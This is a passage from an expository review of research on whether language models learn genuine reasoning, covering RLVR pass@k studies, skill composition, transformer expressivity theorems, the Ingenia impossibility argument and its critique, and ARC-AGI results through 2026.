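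The location of errors can also help distinguish slips from a wrong rule. Slips should be scattered fairly evenly, while a wrong rule, such as "larger than" for "at least as large as", produces errors only where it disagrees with the right one. If BERT predicts answers from the number of rules, its errors should be concentrated in problems with many rules and the answer "false", or with few rules and the answer "true".

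Researchers can also look inside the network. In the version of BERT with hand-set weights, each layer adds one round of deductions to the list of established facts. Finding such a list in a trained network would be better evidence of rule learning than a test score, because it would give a reason to expect right answers on untested problems. Such a list is much harder to find in a large language model, which may do part of the reasoning in its written steps.

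No set of tests can rule out that a network is relying on a large enough collection of patterns. But there are about 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, far too many for any network to memorize their sums, so a network that adds random pairs correctly must have learned a method that works for nearly all of them. The method may still fail in cases that random tests seldom include, such as sums with an unusually long run of carries. A tester therefore needs to guess which wrong rule the network might have learned and choose problems on which that rule gives the wrong answer.

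## Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability or bring out what was there?

If reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) only strengthens attempts that a base model already makes, a trained model can solve only what its base model could have solved given enough tries. Human text would then limit learned reasoning, and Roitblat's objection to reward would apply to language models too. If RLVR can also build abilities that the base model lacked, this limit does not follow.

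### One attempt and many attempts

Average scores can't settle the question, because a base model might be able to solve a problem and still usually fail. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and pass@k is the average of this over all the problems.

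Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves each of them 1% of the time. Its pass@1 is 1%, and its pass@256 is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. Training then raises the success rate on one problem to 60% and lowers it on the other to zero. Pass@1 rises to 30%, but pass@256 falls to about 50%, because the trained model never solves the second problem. The base model scores higher from 69 attempts onward. The trained model is the better choice for someone who wants a single answer, even though the base model can solve more problems.

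### The case that RLVR only brings out existing ability

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, before and after RLVR. The tests covered mathematics, programming and geometry problems with pictures, and allowed up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. In all three subjects the trained models did better on one attempt, but the original models caught up as the attempts increased. In mathematics, the original models overtook the trained ones after tens or hundreds of attempts. The paper was a runner-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

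The problems that the trained models solved were nearly all ones that the original models could solve too. On the 2024 AIME, a base model with 7 billion adjustable numbers solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In one batch of programming problems the trained model solved 20, and only one of these was new. As training went on, pass@1 kept rising while pass@256 fell, as the percentages from another training run with a model of this size show:

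| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Six versions of the reinforcement learning algorithm gave similar results. By contrast, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts, so a small model can gain new ways of reasoning from a stronger one.

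Yue and colleagues also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions to two AIME problems. These solutions were about as probable as the base model's more typical ones, so Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model already contained them. But their measure, perplexity, averages over all the tokens in a solution, so it can stay low even when a few decisive tokens are very unlikely. Suppose the base model gives 990 tokens a probability of 0.9 each and ten others a probability of 0.01. The ten unlikely tokens raise the perplexity only from 1.11 to 1.16, yet the base model would choose all ten only once in 10²⁰ attempts.

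The number of attempts also matters. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even randomly chosen tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. Their finding is about what a base model can do in a few hundred attempts.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The answer to an AIME problem is always a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that made 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of guessing it at least once, so a base model's success after many attempts may be partly luck.

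Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading solutions to the hardest problems. For five of the six AIME problems that the base model rarely solved and whose solutions they could judge, they found at least one solution with correct reasoning. But such judgements are difficult. One of the two base-model solutions they print as correct contains two arithmetic errors that cancel. The problem concerns a town of 900 people, who all own candy hearts, while 195 also own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs and 562 own a garden spade. The task is to find how many people own all four things, given that 437 own exactly two and 234 own exactly three. The model adds up the four groups of owners to 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later works out 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. It still arrives at the correct answer, 73.

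Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. They had another language model judge the reasoning several times, and they read doubtful cases themselves. For a model with 32 billion parameters, they got the same result as Yue and colleagues when they checked only the answers, but when they also checked the reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was especially large on the 2025 problems, which were too recent to be in the base model's training text.

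Training showed less benefit on other tests. The base model could already solve most problems in two easier sets, and training brought no improvement on a set that included a lot of physics. The judge may also have given the base model lower marks because its writing was untidy. Still, the AIME results weaken the claim that RLVR narrows the range of problems a model can solve, since some of the ability that seemed to be lost was probably guessing.

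Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only the final answer can improve reasoning. Suppose half of a model's attempts use sound reasoning and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half use faulty reasoning and reach it 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.5, so sound attempts average 0.4 above that and faulty ones 0.4 below. Training then favours sound reasoning even though nothing checks the reasoning directly. This works only if sound reasoning succeeds more often than faulty reasoning, which is not guaranteed, as the shortcuts that BERT learned show.

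### Whether longer training would help

Yue and colleagues may have stopped training too early. Their 450 steps used about 460,000 attempts, compared with about 5.3 million for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Wen and colleagues report that Mingjie Liu and others, who studied prolonged training, suspected that earlier experiments had covered too few subjects and ended before real exploration could begin. Liu's group saw new patterns of reasoning emerge, but also some loss in pass@k. In the table above, pass@256 fell at every stage, which gives no reason to expect that more of the same narrow training would help.

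### Combining skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, looked for new abilities using a task that no training text could contain. They made up functions that change strings of letters and gave them uninformative names such as func_16. A language model first learned each function separately. It then had to predict the result of applying one function to the output of another, without seeing the definitions. For example, if one function reversed a string and another doubled it, applying both would turn "abc" into "cbacba".

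Reinforcement learning on problems with a single function did not teach the model to combine functions. When Yuan and colleagues added some problems with two functions, the model also improved on problems with more functions than it had practised. Training the model on its own correct attempts, as STaR does, did not have this effect. The base model caught up after many attempts on problems with one function, and to a lesser extent on those with two, as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. It stayed well behind on problems with three or more. Yuan and colleagues therefore think that earlier tests missed new abilities because they used problems that the base model could already solve fairly often.

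The ability to combine steps also carried over to Countdown, a version of the game of 24 in which the target number varies. The model had learned Countdown's basic skills but had not practised combining them.

Park, Kaur and Arora trained models on Countdown itself in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025). They found that RLVR helped models solve problems with more numbers than the training problems had, and problems with arrangements of operations not seen in training. The models still struggled when most of the calculation was on the right-hand side of the expression, as in 20 − (3 × (9 − 5)).

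Training models to combine skills also works in ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training on pairs of problems where solving the second requires the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion parameters reached 69% accuracy after this training, compared with 40% after training on separate problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 58%.

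A model may need to see some combinations before RLVR can build on them. In an experiment with chains of small algebra problems, *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts worked well if the model had first studied worked examples with two parts. Without those examples, the training brought no improvement, although the model could solve each part separately. The paper notes a tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues. One possible explanation is that Yuan's group trained on combinations of two, which a model may occasionally get right, while a model that always fails on longer chains gets no signal to learn from.

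### Many small improvements

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that better performance on single steps can be enough to make new problems solvable. If a model gets each step of a five-step problem right 30% of the time, it solves the problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If training raises the success rate for each step to 70%, this becomes 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Wang and colleagues would count this as a new ability, because they treat a problem as beyond a model when the model's success rate is below about 2.3%, roughly the highest rate consistent with 128 failures in a row.

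By the standard of Yue and colleagues, reinforcement learning has not added reasoning ability. A model with a success rate of 0.24% will probably fail 128 times in a row, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. The two groups can therefore describe the same improvement in opposite ways.

The distinction between adding an ability and bringing out an existing one matters less for long problems. On a 20-step problem, a model that gets each step right 30% of the time succeeds about once in 29 billion attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in 36% of attempts. The first model's correct solutions are too rare to find by sampling, so making existing steps more reliable has the same practical effect as adding an ability.

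To test their idea, Wang and colleagues trained models on single operations in four made-up systems of algebra, then gave them problems with two to five operations. The success rate on whole problems correlated with the product of the success rates on the individual steps, at 0.69 to 0.96. Some skills got worse during training. RLVR maximises the average reward, so a model can lose a rare skill if that improves a common one, as in the two-problem example.

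### Problems the model never solves

With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around this with limited help from a teacher model. They had a model attempt each training problem 256 times to find the ones it could barely solve or just failed to solve. The teacher wrote solutions for 20 of these, and the model trained on them before a round of ordinary reinforcement learning. They did this three times, measuring the improved model's limits again each time.

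Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. This is good evidence that training can raise the limit Yue and colleagues found, but not that reward alone can, because some of the new reasoning came from the teacher. Sixty worked solutions is a small amount, though, and a human student might need as many.

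### A few choices in each solution

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined where in a solution the improvement comes from. On 120 AIME problems, RLVR raised the pass@1 of a 4-billion-parameter model from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write solutions, but substituted the RLVR model's token whenever the two models disagreed about the most probable next one. Replacing about 4% of tokens in this way recovered 90.5% of the improvement.

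Part of the effect came from the first word. The trained model usually began with "Alright", and making the base model begin that way raised its score to 13.2%. Later replacements added another 5.2 percentage points. But rules that made the base model write "Wait" in set places lowered its score to between 0.3% and 6.3%. Since the trained model also wrote "Wait" often, its advantage came partly from where it used the word.

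Zhang, Lu and colleagues also tested the idea that RLVR merely makes the base model's most probable solutions more likely. They used a sampling method that does this directly, without training. The method helped a little on an easier test but did not consistently improve results on the AIME.

Letting the trained model make only these choices also avoided some of the loss of variety. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

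| Attempts | Base model | Trained model | Base model with replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

At 256 attempts, the combination's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. Zhang, Lu and colleagues caution that the combination uses two models at every step and that its results do not prove RLVR created solutions the base model could never write.

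Even so, the result makes the distinction between "adding" and "bringing out" less clear. The base model could write 96% of the text, and RLVR improved the decisions about which step to take next. If reasoning is a search for the right steps, those decisions are a large part of it. But many of the replacements only changed the wording, so the important decisions may make up much less than 4% of the text.

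### Where the findings conflict

Several of these studies disagree more about what to measure than about the results. Yue and colleagues' main result was that a base model catches up with its reinforcement-trained version on contest mathematics when only final answers are scored. Wen and colleagues reproduced this, as did Zhang, Lu and colleagues.

The programming results are harder to reconcile. Yue and colleagues found the usual pattern in programming, even for a model that had been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 before reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues tested two other models with a similar start, and both still outperformed the models they started from on recent programming problems, even with many attempts. Lucky guesses can't explain this, because a program has to pass a set of tests. The most likely cause is a difference in training, which would mean the limit comes from particular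 training runs, not RLVR in general.

Researchers also disagree about whether practising skills separately is enough for a model to combine them. Wang and colleagues found that it was, but Yuan and colleagues did not. *OMEGA* (2025) supports Yuan's group. Models trained separately on two mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each but usually failed problems that required both, and they scored near zero on problems that needed a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise finds that practice on combined tasks improves the separate skills, but that practice on separate skills may not improve performance on combined tasks. Perhaps the models Wang's group used could already work through a long expression one operation at a time and only needed to become more accurate. Training on combined tasks seems the safer choice.

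How familiar a subject is to the base model may explain much of the rest. *What reinforcement learning can teach language models about reasoning* (2025), from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, describes models trained on 92,000 problems from six subjects. It reports that training in mathematics, programming or science, which are all common in pretraining text, improved performance in the other two. Performance on logic puzzles and simulations, which are rarer there, improved only with training on the same subject. On one kind of logic puzzle, the trained models also solved more problems than their base models when both were given many attempts. RLVR may therefore mostly bring out existing ability in familiar subjects and teach more in unfamiliar ones. This would fit both Yue and colleagues' results on contest mathematics and Yuan and colleagues' results on made-up functions.

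None of these experiments used a leading laboratory's largest model. AI systems solved open problems in late 2026, which shows that they can go beyond what people have written, but the companies have not disclosed enough to tell how much of that ability came from RLVR.

### Subjects without an automatic check

Even if RLVR adds abilities, they may not extend to work that no program can grade. Helen Toner's *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* explains that laboratories train heavily on mathematics and programming mainly because they can grade the solutions at scale. MBZUAI's results are discouraging, since training on mathematics did not help even with logic puzzles, which have definite answers.

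*Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona, 2025) tested whether models that reason well about mathematics can also follow scientific arguments, using seven tasks based on research papers, peer reviews and grant proposals. In one task, the model had to decide whether a sentence in an author's reply agreed with a reviewer, disputed the reviewer's point or did neither. OpenAI's o3 was right 49.5% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 32.5% of the time, about what guessing among three answers would give. Llama 3.1, a much smaller model without comparable training in reasoning, scored 40%.

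o3 did better on other tasks. It scored 96% at picking out testable claims in grant proposals, against 72.5% for Llama. It also scored 99% at recognising evidence for a claim, but 98% of the examples in that task had the same answer, so the score is little evidence of ability. The scores for written replies to reviewers measured similarity to the authors' actual replies, which penalises good replies that make different points.

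Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona conclude that skill in scientific argument does not come automatically with general reasoning and needs its own training. Their results support this for some tasks and for models from 2025. They are weaker evidence about RLVR, because o3 differs from Llama in far more than its training by reward. A better test would be to train one base model by reward on mathematics and programming alone, and have people judge its arguments from before and after training without knowing which were which.

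The study also shows that an uncheckable task can become checkable. People had already labelled the sentences, so a program could grade the answers, and the obstacle in this case was the cost of the labels. A model with 3 billion parameters, trained on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, did better than o3 at judging whether authors agreed with their reviewers.

### Practice that costs little to repeat

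Dwarkesh Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) argues that AI systems need to be able to practise a task many times in parallel from the same starting point, as well as have the results checked automatically. Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, calls this property of a task "grindability". He wondered why AI systems had improved more slowly at using ordinary websites than at programming. It is easy to check whether an order went through, but Amazon would block a thousand copies of an AI system from practising the same purchase, whereas each copy can work on its own identical version of a piece of software.

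Repetition matters because a model learns so little from each attempt in RLVR. According to Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a model may write thousands or millions of tokens before it receives a single bit of information about whether its answer was right. It gets even less from a problem it solves 1% of the time, about 0.08 bits per attempt on average, because the result is nearly always failure.

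Engineers can build copies of websites, and Patel expects AI systems to take over that job. But nobody can rerun an election, a court case or the first five years of a company a thousand times to learn which decisions helped. The comparison with websites is weaker evidence than this argument, since Patel also gives other reasons for the slow progress. Pretraining data contains fewer good examples of screens than of text, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens.

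Patel also presents the reply from those who expect RLVR to be enough. If a model trains on enough different tasks, it may learn how to plan, recover from errors and pick up new skills, and then use these abilities to run a business or an election campaign. Inefficient training would matter little because a laboratory would train the model once and use it in billions of conversations. Patel considers this an open question but doubts that skills transfer so well. His evidence is a remark by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that models may do worse on texts longer than those they trained on. As Patel partly admits, this is weak evidence about transfer between different kinds of work.

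Patel proposes letting models learn from the work they do for users. After a long session, the original model would be trained to match the predictions of the copy that had seen the whole session. This would not require an automatic check on each task, but the copy would need to have learned the right things. RLVR would still be useful for making a model competent enough to start learning this way.

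In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply to an earlier essay by Patel, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that some of this requires a change in training. Patel had complained that an AI co-writer picks up his preferences during a session and then loses them. Mowshowitz answers that Patel could do much more with better tools. That seems right for preferences a person can write down. For other skills, Patel compares relying on notes to teaching the saxophone by having each student try it once and then leave written advice for the next student, who has also never played.

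## Is the range of models that can be learned too small?

Training chooses a function from a set called the hypothesis class, and better practice cannot teach a system anything outside that set. Thomas and other critics think the set is too narrow for general reasoning. Their claim, called the model-choice limit, could mean that a network cannot compute the right function, or that training cannot find it. It could also mean that no function fixed in advance is enough, because a reasoner has to build a new explanatory model when a new problem arrives.

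### What a transformer can compute

A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers (61 in DeepSeek-V3-Base). Each layer processes all the tokens at once, so a longer problem gets more parallel computation but no more sequential steps. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer can compute only what a shallow circuit can if it answers immediately and its internal numbers have limited precision. A shallow circuit has the same small number of stages however long the input is.

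Shallow circuits can add, multiply and sort, but they probably can't follow every long chain of deductions. In the logic problems that Zhang and colleagues gave BERT, each round of deductions may depend on the one before, and a network whose weights they set by hand used one layer per round. A problem with 1,000 rounds would need about 1,000 layers unless some shortcut did many rounds at once, and most computer scientists believe that no general shortcut exists.

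The theorem is about problems that grow without limit, so it doesn't show that a large network must fail at problems of ordinary size. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the input is a list of swaps. Following the ball one swap at a time takes one stage per swap, but a network could combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on, which would handle a million swaps in 20 stages.

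Writing out steps removes the limit, because the network reads every token it has written before producing the next. In the cups problem, it can record where the ball is after every swap. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the benefit depends on how the number of steps grows with the problem's length. If it grows only with the logarithm of the length, the steps add little. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can solve problems like the one with the cups. If it can grow polynomially, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

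One of those problems is running a given program for a given number of steps. A single transformer with fixed weights could therefore, in principle, carry out any program in its prompt by writing out each stage of the computation. This makes it more like a general-purpose computer than the pocket calculator in Thomas's argument. Its maximum text length limits the computations it can carry out, as limited memory does for every real computer.

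### Being able to represent a method and being able to learn it

These theorems show only that suitable weights exist. BERT could represent the correct logical method, but training gave it shortcuts instead. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, finds that a surprising number of objections to language models are about learning, even when they seem to be about what a network can represent. One example is LeCun's objection that language models have no model of the world. A large enough network could represent such a model, so the issue is whether training on text produces one.

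Some objections concern what language models can represent. Critics have compared them to older programs that predict the next word from a fixed number of preceding words. Such a program cannot add numbers of arbitrary length, because the digits it needs may be too far back. A transformer doesn't have this limitation when the text fits within its maximum length.

Eran Malach's *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) proves that even a very simple next-token predictor can learn to approximate any function that a computer can compute efficiently, as long as its training examples include suitable intermediate steps.

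Suppose each example shows the positions of 50 switches and whether an odd number of switches in some hidden group are on. There are about 10¹⁵ possible groups. Any wrong group gives the right answer for exactly half of all switch settings, so a guess that is wrong about one switch scores no better than one that is wrong about thirty. Training by small corrections therefore has no information about which corrections to make. Suppose the examples also show a running tally, "odd" or "even", after each switch. The tally changes only at switches that are on and belong to the group, so the learner can work out separately whether each switch belongs.

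Even without the tally, ordinary algebra can almost always identify the group from about 60 random examples, so the difficulty comes from the learning method, not a lack of evidence. Malach's theorem also assumes that somebody supplies the steps. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model must find useful steps itself, starting from those it has seen in human text, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

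### No free lunch

No learning method can be good at finding every function. Suppose a rule gives a yes or no for each combination of three yes-or-no facts. There are eight combinations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. As with Valiant's flowers, half of the rules that fit the examples give yes for any combination the learner has not seen, and half give no. Every learner therefore gets half of the unseen cases right on average over all 256 rules, and a learner that does better than this on some rules must do worse on others. Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems.

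Majumdar (2026) uses them in *The Relativity of AGI* to argue against defining AGI as the ability to learn any task. He also rejects defining it as the ability to solve any problem, because no program can solve certain problems, such as predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. If the definition covers only some problems, whether a system counts as AGI depends on which ones. Majumdar concludes that a claim about AGI is undefined until it specifies the tasks, how often each occurs, how to score them and what resources the system may use.

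This is a fair criticism of loose definitions, but it is no reason to think that machines in particular cannot reason generally. Majumdar notes that people do not meet such a standard either, because their abilities suit a particular environment.

The average over all rules is also a misleading guide to the real world, because almost all rules have no pattern. With 20 yes-or-no facts there are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ possible rules, and fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰¹ of them can be described in 10,000 bits or less. The rest are close to random tables, which nobody expects a reasoner to learn. A learner needs an inductive bias that suits the problems it will meet.

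### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have proved that no feasible method can learn human-like intelligence from data. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation and that a suitable program therefore exists, but they deny that anyone could find it in a realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data about human behaviour and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Each piece of data pairs a situation s with something that a person might do in it. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

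Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of those that people might show in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, choosing at random succeeds 1% of the time, and Ingenia's program has to do slightly better. The required improvement, ε(n), can shrink as n grows, for example in proportion to 1/n². The learning method also doesn't have to work every time. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning and deliberately set the standard very low, so that failing to meet it would be more significant.

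Their proof depends on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples of inputs labelled 0 or 1 and must say which of two cases holds, with a promise that one of them does. Either a short, fast program gives the right label every time, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. A 2022 proof by Shuichi Hirahara implies that no fast method can always tell which case holds, given a standard assumption about hard problems.

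Now suppose Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat the inputs as situations and the labels as behaviours, and run Ingenia's method on the examples.
2. Repeat this several times, and test each resulting program on new examples.
3. If the best program does noticeably better than a coin, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

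If a perfect program exists, Ingenia's method will very probably find one that beats the coin in at least one run. If no perfect program exists, no program beats the coin, so the method cannot find one. The procedure would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so Ingenia cannot have such a method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human-like only until someone tests it rigorously. They conclude the same about individual abilities such as reasoning and language, because these also have to work in an unlimited range of situations. In their view, building the abilities one by one would not help, since a fast way to build and combine them would also be a fast way to build the complete system.

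### Whether human behaviour is that hard to learn

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof uses no facts about people, so one could replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, without changing the mathematics. The proof would then show that no feasible method can learn to classify those photographs, but a neural network did so in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

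The first step of the procedure is mistaken. Ingenia's method is supposed to work on data about human behaviour, but this step runs it on data from some other source. The method could fail on that data and still work on human behaviour, so there is no contradiction. The proof would be valid only if Ingenia's method had to work on data from every source that a fast program could imitate. The theorem would then mean only that no fast method can learn everything, which has been well known since Valiant's work in the 1980s. Guerzhoy compares this with logic puzzles made of switches and rules, which are hard in general but easy if each rule mentions only two switches.

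Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij, in reply, stresses that the theorem covers only data that a fast program could generate. This restriction is too weak, because it still allows labels that come from a cryptographic function designed to look random, and nobody has shown that human behaviour is like that. Van Rooij and colleagues could also answer that Ingenia may use any method, and therefore any inductive bias. But the proof then shows only that no single bias suits every source of data. The network that learned ImageNet, for example, applied the same small detectors across the whole picture, a bias that suits photographs.

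Repairing the proof would require defining human-like behaviour mathematically and showing that it is hard to learn. One possible approach uses the fact that people can carry out complicated algorithms with pen and paper, including some that scramble their input. If the data left out the intermediate steps, a learner might be unable to predict the results. Guerzhoy replies that including these steps could make learning easier, as it does in Malach's theorem. Leaving out crucial information can make any learning problem impossible. For example, nobody could learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, but this reveals little about intelligence.

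Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof but not necessarily its conclusion, and he does not claim to have shown that AGI is possible. In his later paper, he adds an argument from evolution. A physical process on Earth produced beings with human-level language. If no such process could do this in a feasible amount of time, either their appearance was an extremely unlikely accident or problems that computer scientists believe to be hard are really easy. This is a good reason to think some feasible process leads to human-level intelligence. It is weaker evidence about AI-by-Learning, because evolution did not have to reproduce anyone's behaviour from examples.

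### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Some of these results depend on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard, so the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 might have affected them.

| Result | Assumption about hard problems | Effect of the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| A transformer answering at once can do only what shallow circuits can | None | None |
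| It cannot follow every long chain of deductions | Shallow circuits cannot solve every problem that takes polynomial time | None |
| Written steps let transformers solve every problem that takes polynomial time | None | None |
| Simple predictors can learn from examples with suitable steps | None | None |
| No free lunch | None | None |
| Ingenia theorem | No polynomial-time method, even one that makes random choices, solves every problem of the same kind as 3-SAT | The theorem stands, but there is less reason to expect exponential cost |

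The hypothesis was that 3-SAT takes exponential time. The Ingenia theorem relies only on the weaker assumption that 3-SAT takes more than polynomial time. The new algorithms for 3-SAT have running times that grow faster than any polynomial but more slowly than any exponential.

The refutation weakens the way van Rooij and colleagues describe their theorem. They write that learning would take an astronomical amount of resources and that AI systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations. The theorem's assumption never implied exponential growth, and the refuted hypothesis was the usual reason for expecting it. In practice this makes little difference, because the new algorithms help only with puzzles far larger than any that people want to solve.

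### Chollet's case for program synthesis

A system that can represent and learn many things may still fail when it meets something new. François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence (ARC-AGI) in 2019 to test for this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, built from simple ideas such as counting, movement and symmetry.

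Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, explained why language models did badly at the time. Chollet described a language model as a database of small programs memorized in training, from which a prompt retrieves the best match. He cited the Caesar cipher as evidence. It replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, and language models could decode it only when that number was common in examples on the web. Chollet compared such a system to a road network, which can take people only where there are already roads, and intelligence to a company that can build new ones. He considered this a limit of deep learning in general.

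As an alternative, Chollet proposed program synthesis, which means searching for a program that explains the given examples. A program that fits three pairs of grids is an explanatory model of the puzzle, and it gives exact answers for new grids. The difficulty is the number of possible programs. With 100 basic operations, there are 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ programs of ten steps. If a neural network could narrow the choice at each step to three plausible operations, only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 would remain. He therefore wanted to use a neural network's learned intuition to guide an exact search, as a chess player calculates only the few moves that look promising.

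The scores in October 2024 supported him. A simple program search had won the first ARC contest, in 2020, with 19%, and refined versions later reached 36%. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 21%. Ryan Greenblatt had reached 43% by having GPT-4o write about 2,000 programs for each puzzle and testing them on the examples. Knoop estimated that beating the test this way would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle, and did not think that would count as AGI.

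### Finding the rule or predicting the answer

A solver can also skip the program and predict the new grid directly from the examples, which is called transduction. Finding a program first is called induction here. A group that included Kevin Ellis and Zenna Tavares compared the two in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024) by training neural networks of the same design on the same artificial puzzles, some to write a Python program and others to predict the answer.

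The two kinds of network solved different puzzles. Those that wrote programs did better on puzzles that required exact calculation or combined several ideas, while those that predicted the answer did better on puzzles that depended on a vaguer visual impression, such as what a pattern would look like without the noise. Together, they came close to average human performance on the original test.

A solver that writes a program can run it on the examples and reject it if it fails, but a solver that predicts the grid directly has no such check. In the experiment, however, a trained network wrote the programs, and it proposed new explanatory models even though its weights were fixed. The experiment therefore does not support program synthesis as an alternative to learning.

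### Scores from 2024 to 2026

AI models mostly solved the original test soon after Knoop and Chollet's talk. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5%, at a cost of about $4,500 per puzzle. A year later GPT-5.2 cost about $12 per puzzle, largely because it made fewer attempts in parallel.

ARC-AGI-2, introduced in 2025, leaves out puzzles that a brute-force search can solve, and its puzzles usually combine two or more rules. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered that year's contest and the best private score was 24%. ARC Prize lists NVARC as the winning team. A year later, four teams passed the grand prize threshold of 85%, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. The best of them, Fields Model, scored 91.25%.

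ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, uses small interactive games without stated rules or goals. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard setup, which lets it choose what notes to keep. It scored 99.9% with a different setup, called a provider adapter (EconoTimes, 2026). Faisal adds that GPT-6.2 Astra later reached 100% with an adapter, while the best contest entry, by Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%.

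The table compares scores with a known cost or computing power. It includes two systems from 2026, AlexNot and a set of agents built by Simon Frieder.

| Date | System | Test | Score | Cost or computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% | About $4,500 per puzzle |
| November 2025 | NVARC | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24.0% | $0.20 per puzzle |
| 2026 | AlexNot | ARC-AGI-2, public | 13.3% | $0.000035 per puzzle |
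| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private | 62.7% | $26,000 in total |
| December 2026 | Frieder's agents | ARC-AGI-2, public leaderboard | 87.2% | Four graphics processors for 12 hours |
| December 2026 | Frieder's agents | ARC-AGI-3, public leaderboard | 75.6% | One graphics processor for nine hours |

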